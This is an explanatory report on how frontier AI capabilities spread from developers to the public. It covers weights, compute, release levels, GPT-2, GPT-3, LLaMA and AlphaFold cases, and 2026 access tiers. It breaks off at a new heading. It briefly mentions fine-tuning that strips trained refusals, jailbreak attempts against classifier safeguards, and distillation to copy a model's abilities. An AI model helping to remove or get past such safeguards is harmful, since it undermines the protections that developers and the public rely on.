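# How frontier AI capabilities spread from the labs to the public, and what decides who gets access

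## What has to spread before others can use a powerful AI system?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Other people get the same abilities later, if at all, by using a website, paying to connect their software to a model, downloading a model, or building one that works about as well. Researchers use the word "diffusion" for this spread of models, code, data and know-how from the first developer to others. Faster diffusion lets places like hospitals and universities benefit from a model sooner, but a model that can write malicious software does more harm when more people can run it unsupervised.

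A powerful AI system has several parts that can spread separately, and some of them are close to useless alone.

### How developers make and run a model

Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training sets these numbers automatically. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a developer first collects and cleans a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a program called the training code runs this data through the model and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs).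 In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers, and also trains it to refuse some harmful requests. All this computing work, and the hardware that does it, is usually called compute.

Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To write each token, the computer passes the text so far through the network, picks a likely next token and adds it to the text. A thousand-word answer takes more than 1,300 of these rounds. So inference also needs compute, for as long as anyone uses the model.

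Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can use it without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means giving it a short extra round of training on new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to legal drafting or to a language with few speakers, but it can also remove the model's trained refusals. Researchers with the weights can examine the network's internals, which they can't do through a chat window, but they can learn little from the weights about where the model's abilities came from. For that they need the training data. With both the code and the data, others can rebuild the model if they can pay for the compute.

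Developers also need know-how that does not come in a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. It reports that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the compute a language model needed for a given level of performance. A developer who knows these techniques can therefore build the same model for a fraction of what a developer without them would spend.

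### Code without weights, weights without hardware

DeepSeek V3 shows that some of these parts are of little use alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in December 2024. It has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them to process each token.

If DeepSeek had published only its code and data, anyone who wanted the model would have had to repeat the training run. That run took 2.788 million GPU hours on 2,048 chips and cost $5.576 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. This is eight weeks of computing on hardware few people own. The figures cover only one successful run, and developers also pay for experiments and preparation. For Olmo 3, a model family from the American research institute Ai2, the final runs took about 1.49 million of the project's roughly 13.2 million GPU hours, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*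 (2026), although the larger figure adds up hours on chips of different speeds.

DeepSeek published its model's weights, which fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The H200, a data-centre GPU that sold for roughly $32,000 in early 2025, holds 141 gigabytes, so four of them can't hold the weights, and running the model takes additional memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives eight as the recommended number. Eight cost about $256,000, not including the servers around them, so someone with only a laptop can download the weights but can't practically run the model.

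Someone who obtains a model's weights doesn't have to pay to train the model, but still has to pay to run it. The running cost is easier to manage, because a user can rent hardware by the hour or pay a company that already runs the model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access more generally, since a developer can release a model that most people still have no practical way to use.

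The hardware needed to run a model depends heavily on the model's size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model yet released when it came out in July 2026. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, more than eleven H200s can hold, according to a user's notes on Hugging Face, a site where developers post models for download. The smallest model in the K2-Horizon family, released in November 2026, takes up 2.2 gigabytes and fits easily on an ordinary laptop.

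### From internal use to full release

A developer decides how much of this to hand over. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Who controls the model at each level, and whether the developer can reverse the release, depends almost entirely on where the weights are.

| Level | What outsiders get | Who keeps control | Can the developer undo it? |
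|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen demonstrations | The developer | Nothing to undo |
| Staged release | A weaker version, or early access for a few, with more to follow | The developer, until weights go out | Yes for a service, no for weights already out |
| Hosted access | A website or app | The developer, which can filter requests and ban users | Yes |
| API access | A connection for outside software, sometimes with fine-tuning | The developer, which can monitor and limit use | Yes, though users keep the answers they have collected |
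| Downloadable (open-weight) | The weights | Anyone with a copy, within whatever the licence can enforce | No |
| Fully open (open-source) | Weights, code and data | Anyone with a copy | No |

An API, or application programming interface, is a paid connection through which outside software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers. Models at the first four levels are closed in the ordinary sense, as long as the developer keeps the weights to itself. A company may use a fully closed model for its own research without outsiders knowing that the model exists.

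Staged release fits awkwardly among the six levels because it is a timetable that can end at any of the other five. A leak can also disrupt the timetable. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

At most levels, a developer can also limit access to selected customers, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works fairly well for a service because the developer can cut off anyone who breaks the rules, although people do share passwords. It is unreliable for downloads because an approved researcher can send the file to an unapproved one, and the developer may never find out.

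The "no" in the last two rows needs little qualification. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private disks and other sites, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. The developer also can't fix a flaw in copies that other people hold, whereas one update to a hosted model reaches every user at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall the models.

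A developer can withdraw a service that people have built a business or a research project on, or replace the model with one that behaves differently. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can keep the same version indefinitely and doesn't have to send private data to anyone.

### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and detailed information about the data, all on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because parts were missing or the legal terms were too restrictive.

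The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires developers to publish the training data they may legally share, but only to describe thoroughly the data they may not, such as medical records. Critics want all the data published, because without it nobody can fully reproduce or check the model. The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since the law often lets developers train on data that they may not pass on. Underlying the dispute is a disagreement about whether source code is meant to let others modify a system or reproduce it exactly. Weights, code and a good description give people much of what they need to modify a system. Exact reproduction requires the full data, and even that may not be enough, since developers have trouble repeating their own training runs.

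The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn how to build the next model, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to run or adapt an existing one, provided that the licence allows it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a full release that contains six models, 380 saved versions from different points in training, the training logs, 17 collections of code and 21.6 terabytes of training data. The data take up nearly thirty times as much space as the final weights of the largest model.

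### How capabilities reach people without the developer's help

Publication is only one way for a capability to spread. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier examined nine language models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, and distinguished four mechanisms:

- Open publication: the original authors make a model, dataset, piece of code or method public, or allow someone else to.
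- Replication: another group trains a model from scratch with an identical design, and its scores on the same tests come within 2% of the original's.
- Incremental research: a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and ends up with something as good or better.
- Multiple discovery: two groups arrive at the same idea or result independently.

The 2% rule is stricter than common usage, in which replication means rebuilding another developer's model or method from public information, with no fixed test of how similar the result must be.

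The first developer has less control over each successive route on the list. Keeping the weights private prevents only open publication. Keeping the methods private as well slows replication and incremental research, though rivals can still work from earlier papers and from each other's. The developer has no control over multiple discovery. Secrecy about weights therefore has a limited effect: incremental research was the main way others got the weights of a GPT-3-like model until Meta released its replica in May 2022.

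Rethink Priorities left out staff leaks and espionage, which did not appear to have mattered up to then. Both now belong on any list of ways AI capabilities spread, along with distillation.

Material can be leaked by someone with legitimate access who shares it without permission, deliberately or carelessly, or stolen by someone with no right to it. Weights are an obvious target for theft because copying these files gives a thief the product of the developer's whole investment. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, warned in 2024 that a thief who had the weights could abuse the model almost without restraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

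Know-how is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which outsiders might get hold of these methods. The experts they consulted were at least as worried about people giving methods away as about hackers stealing them. A conference talk or a conversation with a friend can reveal an idea that took years to find. Employees who change jobs also take what they know with them, which security systems don't detect.

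Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires neither the stronger model's weights nor its code, so customers who buy answers through a developer's API can use them to train another model to have some of the stronger model's abilities.

### Four possible gatekeepers

The most visible barrier to access is the developer's own choice, since a company with the only copy of a model's weights can decide whether and when to publish them. If that choice determines who gets access, access should widen sharply when companies publish weights and stay narrow when they do not. If the main barrier is secret know-how, rivals with ample money and chips should fail to match a closed model until its methods become known.

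A lack of money can stop people from training a model or from running one. If money is the deciding factor, the organisations that build strong models should be those with large computing budgets, regardless of what research is published. The GPT-3 cases give some support to this. Rethink Priorities found that access to compute had held developers back most, followed by expertise, though that evidence stops in 2022.

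A government can override all of this. It can forbid a release, tell a company which customers it may serve, or keep advanced chips out of another country. Access would then depend on official orders and on which country the customer is in, even if the developer was willing to sell and the customer could pay.

More than one of these can be true at once, and the answer probably differs between users. A student with a laptop may be able to download the weights of a very strong model but have no machine that can run them. A rival company with a hundred thousand GPUs has the hardware but lacks the weights.

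## What happened when earlier systems were released, delayed or withheld?

AI developers held back several well-known systems between 2019 and 2024, and what followed gives some evidence about which barriers matter. This section covers OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA, and Google DeepMind's protein-structure programs AlphaFold 2 and 3. The language models among them are weak by the standards of December 2026 and cost far less to train than today's, so these delays don't show how far open-weight models trail now.

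### GPT-2: nine months of staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that it had trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening passage with about a page of coherent prose, though it usually took a few tries. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

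In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version with 124 million weights, but not the training code or the dataset. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped the delay would keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

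Larger versions of GPT-2 followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI used the nine months to share the unreleased versions with four research institutions, after long negotiations over the legal terms. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. According to OpenAI, the full model scored 6.91, the next size down 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the next size down. But a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the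 company thought too low to rely on alone.

OpenAI also monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, but no working tools for doing so. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. This is weak evidence that the model was safe to release, since a government or a competent criminal group would be unlikely to plan in public, as OpenAI acknowledged.

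The EFF, an American digital rights group, had objected in February to how OpenAI handled the announcement. It thought that hinting at dangers without giving evidence carried its own risks, but it took no side on whether OpenAI should withhold the model.

Most of the groups that could copy GPT-2 went along with the delay. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had copied it, and none had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model.

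Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, did publish their copy of GPT-2 later in August. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, describes how they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided the cloud computing for the training, worth about $50,000, and the model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, which it wasn't, and that the best tools for spotting machine-written text were models of the same kind.

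The public waited about six months for a model like the full GPT-2, three months less than under OpenAI's release schedule. Although larger models had come out since August, OpenAI completed the schedule, partly to give other developers an example of a staged release.

The students' dataset outlasted their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month. Repeating the early work also became much cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes a recipe for the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published from the start.

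### GPT-3: a paid service and no download

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 but never published the weights. In June it began selling access through an API, with a waiting list. OpenAI later told an American government agency that it chose this approach because sales would help pay for its research, and because it could cut off harmful uses of a service but not of a downloaded model.

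Use of GPT-3 spread quickly on these terms. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that nine months after the API launched, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on it. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021).

The ability to build or own such a model spread much more slowly. Ben Cottier's Rethink Priorities study is the most detailed account of this spread. Seven of the nine models it covers, including GPT-3, were what Cottier called "GPT-3-like", meaning they predicted text, used all their weights for every token, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The other two were weaker models of interest for other reasons. Estimates of how long others took to catch up depend on the definition used.

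| Event | Date | Time since the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes Gopher, a better model, and keeps it private | December 2020 | 7 months |
| Meta offers approved researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a rough equal | May 2022 | 23 months |
| Anyone can download BLOOM, a model of similar size and design | July 2022 | About 25 months |
| Anyone can download a clearly better model | Not by mid-November 2022 | More than 29 months |

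DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders didn't know that anyone had overtaken GPT-3. By May 2022 companies in the United States, China, Israel and South Korea had trained models of this class, but none had made the weights widely available. Cottier was 90% confident about the last row of the table.

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 and give other researchers a model they could study. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers could not make much progress on bias, toxicity and unreliability in large models while a few rich laboratories held all the weights. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but Meta limited the largest to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. It judged the technology too immature for commercial products. OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text, although OpenAI may have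 added safety controls to the version of GPT-3 that Meta tested.

OPT-175B did not quite equal GPT-3. With no worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tasks, did worse on three and gave erratic results on the others. With a few examples, it fell further behind. Its accuracy averaged about 2% lower, which only just met the threshold for a replica in Cottier's study. Cottier acknowledged choosing that threshold partly because Meta had called the two models comparable. A slightly stricter threshold would have made the wait for a GPT-3 replica longer than 23 months.

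BigScience, an open collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, built BLOOM using about $3.4 million worth of computing time from French state research agencies. Rethink Priorities estimated that a user with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million words in a day on rented hardware for about $240. The same amount of text from OpenAI's API cost about $4,000.

### What slowed the copying of GPT-3, and what sped it up

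Cottier of Rethink Priorities estimated what GPT-3 and its replica cost. The ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals, meaning Cottier thought each had a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
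| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The total costs are less certain than the figures for the final runs. Zhang and colleagues put the full cost of OPT-175B, including experiments and downtime, at roughly twice that of the final run, while the study's figures imply about three and a half times. On either estimate, the work had become several times cheaper in two years. Much of the saving came from Meta's use of a newer Nvidia chip, which could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used. Better public software and know-how also helped.

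Compute was still the main obstacle. The study estimated that, for a typical project of this kind, total compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (range 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting GPT-3's raw data (range 7 to 97). Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3 nobody had publicly built such a model without the involvement of a company that specialised in machine learning and had more than $10 million behind it. Universities and state bodies took part only as partners.

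Skilled people were the next scarcest resource. They were scarcer than their salaries suggest, because money can't quickly produce engineers who have trained a model this large. Meta's training log shows why they matter. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. Training also became unstable several times, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved version and adjust the settings.

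Money and skill can partly substitute for each other. The study estimated that with about $2 million for compute (range $0.5–5 million), only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because a lab would have had to get nearly everything right the first time. With about $10 million (range $3–30 million), four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could have afforded failed attempts.

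The volunteer group EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3. In February 2022 it published GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which it had trained on hardware that a cloud company lent it for free. Cottier ranked such sponsorship second among the factors that sped up development of GPT-3-like models, behind publicity about GPT-3 and ahead of free software for large training runs.

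The study's most surprising finding is that publicity about GPT-3 probably sped up work at rival labs. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a similar model, but they weren't convinced that a much larger language model would be worth the money until they saw OpenAI's results. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward the work at both labs by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Public excitement rose most sharply after people with access to the API began posting examples on Twitter. So although the API let OpenAI keep GPT-3's weights private, it also showed rivals what they could gain by training their own model.

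Smaller laboratories gained more from what others had published. The study calls this process a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of tools, datasets, smaller models and methods makes it easier to rebuild an unreleased model. For example, Meta's engineers built OPT-175B using Nvidia's published training code and part of the Pile, a text collection that EleutherAI had assembled without funding. They broke text into tokens with the method OpenAI had published with GPT-2, and copied most of the settings from the GPT-3 paper. Knowing all those settings saved an imitator about 8% of the compute, with a range of 1 to 20%.

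Weaker groups lost the most time when they lacked a resource such as code or data. If someone had already published suitable training code, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner (one to six months) and Meta about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). A shortage of ready-made data delayed EleutherAI by roughly another four weeks.

Delaying publication also seems to have worked to some extent. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months after it could have been ready, and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thought both delays significantly slowed the spread, but did not estimate by how much.

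These numbers deserve caution. They come from about 500 hours of work, largely by one researcher who consulted some 30 experts. Many are informed guesses with ranges spanning a factor of ten, and all concern one kind of model up to September 2022. Cottier also wanted to slow the spread of advanced AI, and was less confident in the resulting policy advice than in the history.

In the study, Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than they had over the previous three years, and 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best ones. Both predictions came true for the companies' strongest models. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, training data and settings, but OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, data, hardware and training method. Since then, neither OpenAI nor Google has published the weights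 of its leading models, though both have released the weights of weaker ones, such as Google's Gemma family and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### LLaMA: a restricted release that lasted a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. As with OPT-175B, it offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. It wanted people without large computing budgets to be able to study such models, and said the restrictions were meant to prevent misuse.

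About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect.

LLaMA's smaller size made its leak more consequential than a leak of OPT-175B would have been. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B fills about 350 gigabytes, too much for any single GPU of the time. The LLaMA version with 13 billion weights fills 26 gigabytes, and in Meta's own tests it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Within weeks, volunteers had compressed the smaller versions enough to run them on laptops. In mid-March, a Stanford group spent less than $600 to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model.

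In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and use commercially, except that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. Meta might well have chosen an open licence even without the leak, because it had been publishing smaller models for years and had business reasons to want outsiders building on its work. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Meta seemed to be backing away from that policy by April 2026.

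### AlphaFold: a rival from a university, then a fight over code

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining that shape in a laboratory can take months. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin at CASP, a contest in which entrants predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. DeepMind outlined the method and said a full scientific paper would follow.

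An academic team led from the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold without waiting for DeepMind to publish AlphaFold 2's detailed design and training methods. The team had only an outline to work from. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match the real ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The main training run took four weeks on 64 GPUs, perhaps half the compute that AlphaFold 2 had needed. RoseTTAFold's paper appeared on 15 July 2021, about seven months after the contest. DeepMind published its own paper and code the same day, so scientists could then use the more accurate program.

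AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, although the journal's policy normally calls for authors to share it. Scientists could use a website with a daily limit, but could not test most potential drugs on it. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for new medicines, and DeepMind said it wanted to give researchers access without undermining that business.

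Hundreds of scientists signed a letter protesting that reviewers and readers couldn't check the results, and that *Nature* had made an exception for a powerful company. The journal's editors replied that private companies now do much important research, and that insisting on full code might keep it out of the literature. Days after the paper appeared, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

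Several groups used the published description to build their own versions in the meantime. The Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had both released theirs by September. DeepMind released its code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use, and offered the weights to academics on request. The protest probably hastened this release, since DeepMind promised it so soon afterwards. That same month, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, which drug companies could use freely. DeepMind never gave the companies the commercial access they most wanted, so they got it from imitators.

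### What the cases have in common

In every case, competitors learned from the announcement that the capability was possible and roughly how to build it, before they had any weights or code. An outline of AlphaFold 2's method was enough for the academics behind RoseTTAFold to come close to its accuracy. For DeepMind and Google, the news about GPT-3 mattered more than its weights or code would have.

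The cost of rebuilding a system then strongly influenced who caught up first. Two students could copy GPT-2 with $50,000 of donated computing, while copying GPT-3 took a large company or a government's supercomputer. A university team could come close to matching AlphaFold 2 because it needed far less compute than GPT-3, which suggests that small groups fall behind in large language models more from lack of money than lack of talent. LLaMA was the exception, because somebody leaked its weights and users didn't have to pay for training.

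The delays range from a week to more than two years, but their average would mean little because some end when a rival privately trains a better model and others when any member of the public can download one. The developers also had different aims. OpenAI planned from early on to release GPT-2 in full but never meant to publish GPT-3, so a short wait for GPT-2 and a long wait for GPT-3 don't show that its judgement improved.

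It is also hard to know how long people would have waited without these decisions. OpenAI saw almost no misuse of GPT-2. The model may never have been dangerous, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or capable attackers may have stayed out of sight. The forum monitoring can't show which explanation is right. The low level of misuse is also a poor guide to more capable systems, since GPT-2 could do little worse than write unreliable propaganda.

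These cases are also not a fair sample. They are famous because the developers announced the systems and someone else then copied or leaked them. A model that a company built and never mentioned would not appear in the record. Every developer here published at least an outline of its method, and most published a detailed paper. Leading laboratories now disclose much less, so rivals who want to copy their systems start with less information than the builders of OPT-175B or Boltz-1 had.

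## Who can use the strongest models today, and what do the labs hold back?

Most people who use a frontier model reach it through a company's website, app or API. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built the strongest models of December 2026 and have not published their weights, so every lawful user sends requests to computers run by the developer or one of its cloud partners. Many don't notice, because the model is built into another company's software.

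OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December, including more than 100 million who paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) put the February figures at about 900 million weekly users and 50 million individual subscribers. In July, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

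These counts come from OpenAI itself, and they overstate how many people use its best model, since free users often get a weaker one. No comparable count exists for downloaded models, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or all the customers of a large company.

### Five tiers of access

| Tier | Who gets in | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | Anyone in a supported country | A capable model with limits on use, often not the strongest |
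| Subscription | Anyone there who pays a monthly fee | Stronger models and higher limits, if the developer has enough hardware |
| API | Developers and businesses that pay per token | The strongest models on general sale, built into their own software |
| Selected customers | Organisations or professionals the developer has vetted | Early access, or a version with fewer safeguards |
| Internal use | The developer's staff, and sometimes outside testers | Models that nobody can buy |

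Access in the first three tiers depends a good deal on money and hardware. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, API customers and businesses on usage-based contracts got full access immediately. Subscribers on monthly plans could use the model at no extra charge for two weeks. After that, they were to buy credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to restore it to their plans. The company said it would rather give subscribers some access early than make them wait.

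OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access by country. Both publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. American sanctions largely force the companies to exclude Iran and North Korea, but the exclusion of China began as their own decision. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned from an unsupported country, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore can't buy access either. Some people in these countries use resellers or disguise their location, and they risk losing their accounts.

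### Claude Mythos Preview: fifteen weeks from first use to general release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason was the model's skill at hacking. In a few weeks of testing it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and often worked out how to exploit them.

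Anthropic started a programme called Project Glasswing to give the model to organisations that could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. The terms limited them to using the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. By June the programme had grown to several hundred organisations around the world, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

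Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general sale nine weeks after the April announcement. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, according to the system card, a safety document that accompanied the model. The public therefore got a model of this class 15 weeks after Anthropic's employees did.

Fable 5's safeguards use separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check each request. If one flags a request as related to hacking, biology, chemistry or attempted distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had offered outsiders rewards for finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets round the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress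 towards one in a short trial.

For some customers this was only a partial release. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 often got Opus 4.8 instead. It also began keeping all business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. A hospital or law firm that needs its data deleted immediately can't use the models on those terms.

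On the same day, Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It suspended both models after government orders in June and later restored them. In October it replaced the invitation-only arrangement with a programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, each with fewer blocks than the public gets.

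Safety may not have been the only reason Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, because the company also had commercial reasons to go slowly. It was short of computing capacity in June and may well have been in April, when it planned to charge more than twice as much for Mythos Preview as it later charged for Fable 5. If it could not have served the public anyway, it gave up little revenue by restricting access. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for the next one. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to impress investors with their growth while reassuring governments about risk.

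The evidence still mostly favours the safety explanation. Software maintainers confirmed and repaired the flaws that Anthropic described. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding them was less clear. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. A hardware shortage can't explain what happened after June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so serving either should take about the same amount of computing, yet Anthropic kept the version without cybersecurity safeguards from most paying customers.

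The distillation filter is harder to classify. Anthropic says it worries that developers in authoritarian countries will copy Fable 5's abilities and release them without safeguards. But the filter also protects Anthropic from competitors, so the company would have good reason to install it even if distilled models were harmless.

### Shorter delays at Google and OpenAI

Other companies now limit their strongest models in similar ways, usually for less time. On 28 October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which it described as its strongest model and particularly skilled in cybersecurity (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). At first, only selected cybersecurity defenders in the Fairwind Program could use it. Google said it would release the model as soon as possible after collecting their feedback and adjusting its safeguards (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking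 the world's no. 1 spot*). Thirteen days later, on 10 November, it announced access for businesses, developers, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Thirteen days is long enough to tune a filter that blocks too much or too little, but it gives defenders very little time to repair their software. The delay therefore probably helped Google's safeguards more than anyone's security. Google had little to gain commercially from making customers wait, but it gained from announcing the model early. On the day of the announcement, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on its main index, with 59 points against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google could advertise that lead almost two weeks before most customers could try the model.

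OpenAI restricted some of Astra's abilities instead of delaying the whole model. At the start of September, it said it would soon release Astra widely. But it had judged that the model had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and it limited the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, Axios reported. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The difference between the public and restricted versions of these models may hardly matter to people who don't work in security or biology.

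### Models that only the labs use

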